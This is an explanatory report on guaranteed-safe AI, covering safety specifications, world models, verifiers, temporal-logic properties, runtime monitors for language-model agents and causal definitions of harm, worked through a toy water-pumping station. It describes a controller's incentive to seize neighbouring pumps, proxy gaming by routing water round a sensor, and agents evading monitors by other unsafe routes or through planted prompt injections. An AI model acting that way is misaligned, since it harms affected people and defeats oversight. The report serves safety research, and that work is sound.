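# Kinds of safety properties proposed for guaranteed-safe AI

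## What a safety specification is and what it must do

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which a powerful AI system acts only with a checkable, quantitative guarantee about the effects of its actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, introduced the name and used it to group several existing research agendas. Each agenda pairs an AI system with a proof, or at least a numerical bound, that the system meets a *safety specification*, which is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects of the system are acceptable. The proof is only as useful as the specification, and much of the difficulty of the approach lies in finding a property worth proving.

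Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly, for any essential requirement on what an AI system does. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, the word covers only requirements whose violations can always be detected within a finite time.

The case for guarantees starts from the limits of testing. Evaluators can find faults by running a set of prompts through a model or having skilled users try to provoke bad outputs, but a clean result shows little about the inputs nobody tried. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison somewhat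 understates the difficulty for AI, because an AI system might plan and find a weakness its designers missed, which a bridge cannot do.

### World model, specification and verifier

An engineer can forbid an AI controller for a town's water pumps to open a certain valve while the pressure exceeds a certain value, and can check that rule from the controller's inputs and outputs alone. A rule that nobody may fall ill from the water is harder to check, because it requires an account of what happens between the valve and the tap. That account is the *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions change the world, including what is uncertain. Dalrymple (2024) therefore argues in *Safeguarded AI* that a specification restricted to inputs and outputs cannot express any physical kind of safety. The remaining component is the *verifier*, the procedure that proves or bounds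 how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The model needs only enough detail to express the specification, and human experts should be able to read and audit it, because the whole guarantee depends on it.

The model can represent uncertainty in two ways. Where engineers have data, they can assign a probability, such as a filter clogging in one hour out of a hundred. Where no single number is justified, which is called *Knightian uncertainty*, the model contains a set of possibilities, and the guarantee must cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the second treatment especially for people. A model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable may be impossible, but anyone can write and read a model in which the night operator either answers the alarm or ignores it. This treatment is pessimistic, because the controller must be safe with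 the worst operator in the set and may have to give up useful actions to achieve that.

The 2024 paper ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by the safety they would give if they worked. At level 1, a pool of human judges relies on intuition. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a text in ordinary language, and at level 3, engineers write by hand some limited properties that a formal language can express fairly easily. A level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want, in all contexts, and hardly anyone proposes to write one. Dalrymple conjectures that a limited set of prohibitions that humans can understand would be feasible to keep and enough for existential safety, which he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

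### A pumping station

A toy model makes the vocabulary exact. One station supplies one district with water, and in any given hour it is in one of four *states*:

- N, normal;
- D, degraded;
- F, contaminated, with people harmed and no way back;
- S, stopped, while the district lives off a reserve tank that lasts 48 hours.

An *action* is what the controller chooses for the next hour. The table gives the chance of each next state.

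| State now | Action | N | D | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | keep pumping | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| N | stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | repair | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| D | keep pumping | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0 |
| D | stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The controller's one other option is to take over the pumps of neighbouring districts, which would then lose control of their water. The takeover makes the home district's water safer by cutting the chance of F tenfold, to 0.00001 an hour under repair and 0.0001 under continued pumping.

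A *policy* is the rule by which the controller chooses its next action from what it has observed and done so far. "Pump in N, repair in D" is a policy. So is "repair in D, but stop after three failed repairs in a row", which requires memory. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions over time, such as normal, pump, normal, pump, degraded, repair, degraded, repair, normal, and so on to the end of the period. One policy can produce many trajectories because each transition is random.

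The controller in this toy example has access to the true state, but a real controller has to rely on instrument readings, and a sensor can show N while the station is in D. The formal definition therefore distinguishes observations from states.

### The formal definition

Write *A* for the set of actions, *W* for the set of world states and *O* for the set of observations. Δ(X) stands for the set of probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) for the set of its subsets. An appendix to the 2024 paper then defines four objects, given here with *W* in place of the paper's letter for states:

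- a policy π : (O × A)\* × O → Δ(A), which turns any finite history of observations and actions into a distribution over the next action;
- a world model m : W × A → P(Δ(O × W)), which turns a state and an action into a set of distributions over the next observation and the next state;
- a safety specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models;
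- a verifier V : Π × M → P([0, 1]), which computes or estimates the value of ψ(π, m).

A guaranteed-safe AI system consists of all four, provided that V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. The world model returns a *set* of distributions because of Knightian uncertainty. For the pumping station defined above, each set contains only one distribution.

Suppose ψ(π, m) is the probability that the station enters F within thirty days, and the town council accepts any value up to 0.001. The verifier may be unable to compute the exact probability for a given policy, but if it can prove that the value lies between 0 and 0.0008, the controller is allowed to run. Other specifications use 1 for complete success, so the permissible set lies at the top of the scale.

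Because ψ takes the whole policy and the whole model as inputs, a specification can cover more than whether a bad state occurs. It can also compare what happens under the controller with what would have happened had the controller done nothing. For example, a specification in Dalrymple's thesis bounds the probability that the AI injures someone who would otherwise have been unhurt.

This generality means that any function into the interval from 0 to 1 qualifies as a specification, even one that gives every policy the highest score, so a proof can be mathematically valid and still worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues add in prose that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification, erring towards overestimating them where feasible. Whether a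 proof is useful depends mostly on these conditions, and no verifier can check whether a specification encodes society's criteria.

### Why the scale must have a top

AI researchers more often express what they want as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. The system then learns to make the total as large as it can. If the station's controller earns one point per cubic metre of water delivered, delivering more water always raises its score. Even a controller that already serves its district well would therefore score higher if it also controlled the neighbours' pumps.

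A safety specification may not be open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues admit bounded reward functions as a special case but exclude unbounded evaluations of the state of the world, because they think a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, after which the pressure to optimise ends. Complete satisfaction is conceivable only if the scale has a maximum.

A maximum score is necessary but not sufficient to remove the pressure to do more. If a controller's score is 1 − 1/(1 + v), where v is the volume of water delivered, the score always stays below 1, but delivering more water always raises it. A permissible set removes that pressure. If the specification requires only that the probability of F be under 0.001, a controller that meets this threshold gains nothing on the specification by lowering the probability further. If the controller must instead make that probability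 as small as possible, it has a reason to seize the neighbours' pumps, because doing so would cut the probability tenfold.

A threshold reduces the need for accuracy less than one might hope, because the controller usually has a task as well, such as delivering water cheaply, and will pursue it right up to the edge of what the specification permits. A capable planner will tend to end up wherever the specification is loose. Engineers often replace a vague notion such as harm with a *proxy*, something easier to define and measure, but a proxy that tracks the real thing in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it under optimisation (Goodhart's law). If they define F by the reading of a contamination sensor, for example, a policy that routes dirty water round the sensor passes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system it constrains plans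 well.

Specifications can also express requirements that reward functions typically cannot. They can use probabilistic temporal logic ("with probability at least 0.99, the station leaves D within five hours"), counterfactual questions, and *hyperproperties*, which are requirements on a set of trajectories taken together.

### The kinds of property on offer

The proposals for what ψ should contain fall into a handful of kinds, each of which the station can illustrate:

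- a bound on the probability of harm: F within thirty days has a probability of at most 0.001;
- respect for the boundaries of people and systems: the controller leaves the neighbours' pumps to the neighbours;
- reversibility: the controller stays where some course of action leads back to normal operation;
- limits on resources and power: it uses no more pumps, electricity or authority than a fixed allowance;
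- guaranteed stopping: it ends its operation at a set time, in a condition that the district can live with;
- safe operating limits: pressure and flow stay inside a region that engineers have marked out.

A bound on harm can conflict with a requirement to respect boundaries. A stricter bound gives the AI more reason to take over the neighbouring pumps, which the boundary requirement forbids.

### A guarantee about a model

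Every guarantee of this sort is relative to the world model. If the real chance of contamination during a repair is 0.01 but the table lists 0.0001, a flawless proof will certify a dangerous station as safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much model error weakens the guarantee. If the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For hourly steps over thirty days, n is 720, so an ε of one in ten thousand gives about 0.93, and an ε of one in a million gives about 0.9993. Even before counting any risk within the model itself, a town that wants a total risk below 0.001 therefore needs a model whose hourly error is around one in a million, and few models of anything involving people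 come close to that.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex for this approach. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee and not a false one. They add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model merely makes explicit. Both replies seem right. A further argument is less convincing. It holds that AI systems could only pose a serious danger by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But an AI system trying to cause harm only needs to predict the results of one plan that works. A guarantee is much harder because it has to cover everything the system might do, in a form that people can audit.

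Operators can close some of the gap while the system is running. A monitor can compare incoming observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup when they disagree. A backup is needed because switching off is not always safe. A car on the road needs its controller, and a district with 48 hours of water needs its pumps again on the third day. Operators can also shorten the *time horizon*, the period over which the guarantee holds, which means a smaller n in the formula above, and require a new proof before the system continues.

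### From gatekeeper to cybersecurity

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding agency, runs the main research programme on these ideas and has committed £59 million to it. Dalrymple's thesis for the programme, written in early 2024, centres on a *gatekeeper*, an AI built to understand the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and to keep that agent within agreed specifications. Dalrymple also had the diplomatic aim of giving the leading players reason to commit to using superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems. On a simple game-theoretic model, they would have that reason if scientists came to agree that such systems could protect humanity from rogue AI within fifteen years, while yielding more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

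The first grants for applications followed that plan. Nine teams received them, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), and one Oxford project set out to write safety specifications for AI that coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. For machine learning, ARIA (2025) offered a single grant of £18 million, with a deadline of 1 October, but never awarded it. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the capabilities the grant was meant to fund would soon arrive by default. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems as well because, according to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had refuted the assumption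 that developers might keep high-risk, dual-use AI from open release.

Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she calls timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "less likely" and turns instead to making society more resilient. The £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof, and the applications start with cybersecurity. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

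Software is a sensible place to begin, because people can in principle describe completely how code on a chip behaves. The obstacle has been the labour involved. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of this work. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), notes that even with a proof, the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attack paths, and the hardware and software that the proof assumes to be sound may fail. A separate team therefore attacks each verified component for one week in every eight. ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

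Ammann still lists water and wastewater operations among the possible later applications. After the change of plan, the first demonstration Dalrymple had in mind was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now depend on. Such a firewall would help keep intruders out of a pumping station, but it would not limit what the station's own controller may do. Someone still has to choose a ψ to set those limits.

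## Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

A council choosing ψ for its pumping station would probably start by demanding that the station never enter F and that the controller eventually repair any fault. Both demands are about safety in everyday speech, but in formal methods they are different kinds of requirement. One hour in F permanently violates the demand about contamination, whereas a station that has been in D for a year might still return to N tomorrow. This difference affects how a verifier can prove that each demand is met and whether anyone monitoring the station could ever detect a violation.

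Leslie Lamport drew the distinction between *safety* and *liveness* in a 1977 paper on proving programs correct. He took both terms from the theory of Petri nets, which model processes that run side by side. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the first formal definition of liveness and proved that every requirement on single trajectories is a combination of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement.

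### Bad prefixes

In this theory, a requirement is the set R of trajectories it allows. Trajectories are infinite, and a run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever. A controller satisfies R if every trajectory it can produce belongs to R.

Here σ is an infinite trajectory and σ[i] is its first i steps. R is a *strict safety property* if, for every σ outside R, there is some i such that σ[i] followed by β lies outside R for every infinite continuation β. Such a σ[i] is called a *bad prefix*. Every violation therefore occurs by an identifiable step, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. For "never F", the record through the first hour in F is a bad prefix.

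R is a *liveness property* if, for every finite trajectory α, there is some infinite β such that α followed by β lies in R. "The controller eventually repairs any fault" qualifies, because any finite record can be extended with hours in N. The only requirement that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that allows every trajectory.

These definitions range over all sequences of states, including those that cannot happen. No action leads from F back to N, so once the station enters F, it will never be repaired. The requirement that it eventually be repaired is still a liveness property, because the definition includes the impossible sequence "F, then N". The classification depends only on the requirement, but determining that the requirement can no longer be met requires a world model.

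Each class has its own method of proof. A verifier proves a strict safety property by finding an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, it needs a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of broken parts left to replace.

### Splitting a requirement in two

Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on single trajectories is the intersection of a strict safety property and a liveness property. The council's two demands together form one such requirement, R, which is that the station never enters F and that every hour in D is eventually followed by an hour in N.

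The safety half consists of all trajectories that have no bad prefix for R. Any record that contains F is a bad prefix. If a record doesn't contain F, adding hours in N forever extends it to a trajectory that R allows, so it is not a bad prefix. The safety half is therefore exactly "never F".

The liveness half consists of R plus every trajectory that the safety half excludes, so it requires that "the station meets R, or it enters F at some point". This is a liveness property because a finite record that includes F already satisfies it, whatever follows, and a record without F can still continue in a way that meets R. Requiring both halves excludes the trajectories that enter F and leaves R. The split is not unique, and an engineer would more naturally write the liveness half as "every hour in D is eventually followed by an hour in N", which works equally well. Alpern and Schneider (1987)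 later showed, in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, how to split a requirement written as an automaton.

The exercise shows what each half guarantees. If the specification says only "never F", a controller can satisfy it with certainty by pumping in N and stopping permanently as soon as it reaches D, because stopping carries no risk of contamination. But that controller pumps for only 100 hours on average, and the reserve tank is empty 48 hours after it stops.

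Adding a deadline fixes the omission and keeps the property within the class of strict safety. Suppose the council requires every hour in D to be followed by an hour in N within five hours. An hour in D followed by five hours outside N is then a bad prefix. This requirement is stricter than the old one, because a repair that succeeds in the sixth hour now counts as a failure. Someone also has to justify the choice of five hours.

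### Notation for the station

Temporal logics express such requirements in one line. Many authors write G for "always" and F for "eventually", but this report uses □ and ◇ because F already names a state. A means "on all paths", E means "on some path", and P stands for probability. A path is any course of events that the station's table allows.

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| □ ¬F | Always: the station is never in F. |
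| □ (D → ◇ N) | Always: whenever the station is in D, it is eventually in N. |
| □ (D → ◇≤5 N) | The same, within five hours. |
| A□ E◇ N | From every reachable state, some path leads to N. |
| P≤0.001 [ ◇≤720 F ] | The probability of entering F within 720 hours is at most 0.001. |

The station does not satisfy the fourth formula, because it can reach F and cannot leave it. It does satisfy the weaker formula A□ (D → E◇ N), which requires a path back to N only from D.

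The last formula belongs to probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose operator compares the probability of a set of paths with a bound. The probability applies to a formula such as □ ¬F, which is true on some paths and false on others. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the full formula A□ ¬F is either true or false in a given state, so it makes no sense to ask for its probability.

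Random systems need this operator. A repair fails about one time in ten, so the table allows a trajectory on which repairs fail every hour forever. That trajectory violates the demand for eventual repair, even though its probability is zero. The formula P≥0.99 [ ◇≤5 N ], evaluated in D, instead requires the station to return to N within five hours with probability at least 0.99. Hourly repair satisfies the formula with a probability of 0.9999, but continued pumping does not, because its probability is only 0.967.

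### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose the controller reads household water meters to forecast demand, and the station publishes its hourly pump settings. The council does not want the settings to reveal which families are away. No single trajectory can violate this requirement. Low settings on a Tuesday reveal that a family is away only if they would have been higher with the family at home, so checking the requirement means comparing the actual trajectory with one that did not happen.

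Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory of such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. Let T be the set of all trajectories that a system can produce. The system satisfies an ordinary requirement R if T ⊆ R, so one can check each trajectory separately. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of trajectories, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H, which depends on T as a whole. Every hyperproperty is again the intersection of a safety part and a liveness part, but the bad prefixes are now finite sets of finite trajectories.

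Their leading example is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that removing every command issued by users with a high security clearance does not change what users with a low clearance observe. For a deterministic system, this means that for every t in T there is a t′ in T with no secret inputs and the same public events as t. For the station, the meter readings are the secret inputs and the pump settings are public.

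An average can also be a hyperproperty. Requiring the mean repair time over all runs to be under two hours is an example, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. Requiring the mean to be under two hours within each run is instead a requirement on single trajectories.

The operators introduced so far follow one path at a time and cannot express noninterference. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, therefore added quantifiers that name several paths together. In their style the council's privacy rule becomes

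∀t ∀t′. □ (in(t) = in(t′)) → □ (out(t) = out(t′)),

where *in* stands for the public inputs and *out* for the published settings. Any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same settings, whatever the meters read. Besides information flow, Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists knowledge and robustness among the requirements that need several executions side by side.

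A verifier can often prove such a rule by proving an ordinary strict safety property of a larger system. Two finite runs are enough to refute the privacy rule, so the verifier can treat two copies of the station as one system and prove that their settings never differ while their public inputs agree. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this method works with k copies for any hyperproperty that some fixed number k of finite runs can refute.

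Restricting a controller further can make it violate a hyperproperty, although it can never make it violate a requirement on single trajectories, since any subset of allowed trajectories is still allowed. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its set of possible outputs reveals nothing about the secret, but a restricted version that always outputs the secret bit reveals it. Similarly, if an engineer adds a rule that the station may only stop when it is in D, no path from D to N remains, and A□ (D → E◇ N) becomes false. A restriction added for caution can therefore undo a guarantee, so the verifier has to run again after each one.

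Several of the specifications proposed for AI are hyperproperties. A bound on the probability of harm concerns the whole distribution of trajectories, so a single run can neither confirm nor refute it. Contamination could occur in the first week even if the monthly risk were 0.001, and a month could pass without any even if the risk were one half. Observing many runs provides evidence, but slowly. To support the claim that the monthly risk is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, the council would need about 3,000 thirty-day periods without contamination, or nearly 250 years, with no changes to the station.

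Recoverability concerns paths that the system did not take. If a station has spent ten hours in D, its record looks the same whether a good repair was available throughout or never. Comparison with a baseline requires knowing what would have happened if the controller had done nothing, which nobody can observe once it has acted. Inside a world model, the verifier can compute both courses of events and compare them, provided the model specifies which chance events they share. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore relies on a world model partly because the specifications it favours refer to trajectories that never occur.

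### What a monitor can enforce

Operators will still want a monitor on the real station, since the model may be wrong. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that observes the steps of one run and halts the system before a forbidden step can enforce only strict safety properties. The definition of strict safety combines three limits on such a monitor. It has to judge the run without reference to other runs, it has to reject a bad run within a finite time, and it cannot allow a bad record in the hope that later steps will make up for it, because the system might stop first.

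A monitor of this type can be very simple. Schneider's example, which forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, needs two internal states, "has not read" and "has read". A station monitor that forbids pumping after a contamination alarm would have the same two-state structure.

Not every strict safety property is enforceable, because halting the system does not always prevent the violation. If the council demands a repair within five hours, the monitor can halt the controller in the fourth hour, but time keeps passing and the deadline can still be missed. Schneider distinguishes a maximum waiting time in seconds, which no monitor can enforce, from one in execution steps, which a monitor can enforce by stopping execution. Stopping execution keeps the system within the step limit but leaves people waiting for water.

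"Never F" raises a similar difficulty. The station enters F by chance, during an action that usually turns out well, and by the time a monitor detects F the harm has happened. To enforce the rule with certainty, the monitor would have to forbid every action that carries any risk of F. In D that leaves only stopping, and a controller that stops there runs the town dry. The council therefore has a good reason to prefer a bound on probability, even though that means giving up run-time enforcement.

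Schneider's result also depends on the monitor seeing every relevant step and on the system being unable to tamper with it. A ban on sending messages covers only the ways of sending that the engineers thought of. A monitor that blocks commands to the neighbours' pumps doesn't stop a controller from emailing a contractor and asking him to turn the valve.

A monitor that can use a model can also predict violations before they happen. Wang and colleagues' ProbGuard learns a Markov chain (a table of transition probabilities) from records of many earlier runs. During a new run, it computes the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. For simulated household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while keeping 80% of the unmonitored agent's task completion. These predictions are useful, but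 they do not yet guarantee safety because they are only as accurate as the learned chain.

### Language-model agents

The theory was developed when programs were small and fixed, but researchers now apply it to agents built on large language models, which act by calling software tools. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, placed a monitor between the agent and its tools. Each rule is a temporal-logic formula over tool calls, for example that no refund may precede an approval or exceed a set amount. Software converts the formula into an automaton that checks every proposed call and blocks any that would violate the rule. The agent then receives a message naming the rule and, where possible, the missing step.

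They tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains such as banking and healthcare, and used 40 tasks from each domain. A written procedure permits some of the requests and forbids others. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the figures are averages over three trials.

| Safeguard | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
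| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal-logic monitor | 90% | 98% |

When the team moved to a weaker model, the prompt's protection fell from 94% to 45%, while the monitor's stayed at 98% because its verdicts do not depend on the model. The setting was about as favourable to the monitor as possible, since the benchmark states its procedures explicitly, with numerical thresholds. Two of the three authors also belong to Sponsio Labs, whose software the monitor grew out of. On a different benchmark, in which attackers plant instructions in documents that an agent reads, 82% of the attacks the monitor missed involved no malicious tool call, so it had nothing to block.

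The experiments also show the liveness problem in practice. A rule that every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation has no bad prefix, so Xiao and colleagues' monitor can only keep it pending and check it again at the end of the session, which serves as the deadline.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, one of which had a much worse result. The safeguard in that study stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation, because they got around each block by another unsafe route. Xiao and colleagues return feedback with each block, which may explain some of the difference, but one study on each side is too few to tell. The review identifies writing specifications as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from plain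 language into a formal planning language had the right meaning, and an automaton enforces a mistranslated rule just as it would a correct one.

Work on hyperproperties for agents is mostly theoretical so far. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) contains a proof of noninterference for programs that call a language model. The property is probabilistic because the model's outputs are random. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) objects that noninterference is too strict for a useful agent, which is supposed to let an incoming email influence what it does. He instead compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys instructions hidden in untrusted content, and counts the real agent as secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. The same objection applies to an AI that manages a water supply if its specification forbids all influence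 on the neighbours, since everyone draws on the same river.

### Where the proposed specifications fall

Several of the proposals for ψ change class with their wording.

| Proposed specification | Example for the station | Class | Can watching one run reveal a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the probability of harm | P≤0.001 [ ◇≤720 F ] | Hyperproperty | No; many runs give statistical evidence |
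| Harm against a baseline | Nobody falls ill who would have stayed well had the controller done nothing | Hyperproperty | No |
| Boundaries, as forbidden actions | The controller never commands a neighbour's pump | Strict safety | Yes |
| Boundaries, as absence of influence | The neighbours observe the same events whatever the controller does | Hyperproperty | No |
| Reversibility | A□ E◇ N | Hyperproperty | Only with a world model that shows there is no way back |
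| Resource limit | The controller never runs more than four pumps | Strict safety | Yes |
| Limit on power, as ability | The controller could not seize the neighbours' pumps if it tried | Hyperproperty | No |
| Stopping, without a deadline | ◇ S | Liveness | No |
| Stopping by a deadline | ◇≤720 S | Strict safety | Yes, at the deadline |
| Safe operating limits | Pressure always stays between two values | Strict safety | Yes, if the sensors are right |

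## What counts as harm

A limit on the probability of F is a limit on harm only if F is harm, which is true in the toy model by definition. An engineer specifying a real station has to say when a household is badly off, what baseline it is compared with, and whether the controller caused the difference.

### A causal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in an appendix to their 2024 paper. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern had already worked out the definition in full in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), and Halpern is an author of both papers.

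The definition starts from a *causal model*, a set of variables in which outside factors such as the weather fix some values and equations determine the others from their causes. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value ("the pump is off") and recomputes the variables that depend on it. One variable is the *outcome* for the person concerned. A *utility* u gives each outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a *default utility* d is the level considered normal for that person in that context.

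Suppose the event X = x occurred and the outcome was o. The event harmed the person if

- u(o) < d, so the person ended up below the default; and
- there are an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

In the simplest case, the causal condition means that o′ would have happened if x′ had happened. The second condition matters when nobody could have reached the default. If the best available operation gives a dying patient a few good months, the patient is still worse off than the default of good health, but the surgeon has done no harm.

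The station's table contains probabilities, but these equations are deterministic. Giving each hour a hidden random draw reconciles them. The draw counts as an outside factor and fixes the result of every possible action in that hour. Suppose a household has utility 1 with safe water, 0.4 with a dry tap and 0 if someone falls ill, and the default utility is 1. The controller repairs a fault in D, and the draw is the one in ten thousand that lets contamination in. If the controller had stopped instead, the household would have drunk clean water from the reserve tank, so the repair harmed the household.

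The repair was still a sensible choice. Beckers and colleagues likewise separate harm from wrongdoing. A doctor who prescribes a suitable drug harms a patient who turns out to have a very rare allergy to it, but does no wrong. This is another reason to limit the probability of harm rather than forbid it outright.

Under this definition, a controller also causes harm if it satisfies "never F" by stopping permanently in D, because a repair would almost always have kept the water running.

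If an engineer sets d to 0, no outcome can fall below it, so nothing the controller does counts as harm. If she sets it to 1, an imperfect outcome counts as harm whenever a different action would have led to a better one.

### Hard cases

Philosophers have tested definitions of harm on short examples. In one, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a definition that only compares what happened with what could have happened implies that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by measuring harm against a default, which in this case is that Robin has no clubs. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default is that he gets them, so Batman does harm him by keeping them. Similarly, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in countries where nobody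 expects one.

The causal structure is the same in all these cases, so only the default distinguishes harming from failing to help. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. The flexibility is less useful to someone writing a specification, who must decide in advance what each affected person may expect. For example, the council must decide beforehand whether the next district has a claim to the station's spare water when that district runs short.

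In another example, the harm would have happened anyway. Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so by the simple test, the heart attack did not harm him. The full definition of causation lets us change an event while holding some other facts fixed at their actual values. The cannonball did not actually kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

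Without this refinement, an AI's specification would excuse damage done just before a disaster that would have caused the same damage. Suppose the controller pumps dirty water an hour before a flood would have contaminated the supply anyway. Under the simple test, which is the only one in the appendix to the 2024 paper, the controller has harmed nobody.

Holding facts fixed causes a problem when a small harm prevents a greater one. Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need ten to take over. The software steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob (utility 0.5) but less severely than the collision would have (utility 0). If one holds fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt without the fence, so steering into it harmed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore define *strict harm*, which also requires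 that the alternative would not in fact have turned out worse. Steering into the fence is harm but not strict harm, whereas doing nothing would have been strict harm. A ban on strict harm would therefore permit steering into the fence, while a ban on all harm would leave the car with no permitted action.

Bob claims that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a possible action and he is right about his driving, hitting the fence counts as strict harm. The result therefore depends on which actions the manufacturer includes in the model.

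*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures the harm to one person as max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), where u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, u(o′) is the utility of an alternative outcome, and d is a default utility. It uses whichever alternative gives the largest value. The obvious way to extend this to many people is to add up their harms, but then enough small harms can outweigh a death. Suppose over-chlorinated water would give 100,000 residents a headache, and each headache counts as 0.00002 of a death. The headaches add up to two deaths, so a controller that minimises the sum would let one resident die to prevent them. The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that most people would reject this trade however many headaches were at stake.

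Beckers and colleagues suggest two corrections. The first adds a penalty when the average harm to a group chosen in advance exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. A group can be one person, so the penalty can protect a single victim. The second replaces each probability with a weight that reflects how people react to it, an idea they take from *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021). They apply it to driverless cars that could halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash by driving 20% slower. Most people prefer the faster car, and the model reproduces this preference by giving the risk a weight of zero.

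A harm bound that gives the risk zero weight seems a poor basis for a specification. The faster cars would kill about 50 more people over 100 million trips, and the bound would count none of those deaths. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers will have to decide how much to rely on such weights.

### Comparison with a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action rather than a default utility. The harm of an action is the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(action)), where both utilities are for the same person in the same circumstances.

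The main example in "Counterfactual Harm" is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Doctors prefer Treatment 1 even though the survival rates are the same. If harm is measured against no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, since half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

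Survival rates alone cannot show this difference, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, the environment can change so that maximising any such objective selects a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. They call an action needlessly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less harm. Their remedy is to subtract a multiple of the expected harm from the utility, which requires a causal model.

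Beckers and colleagues recalculate the example under their own definition, with a cure as the default utility and all three options as alternatives.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
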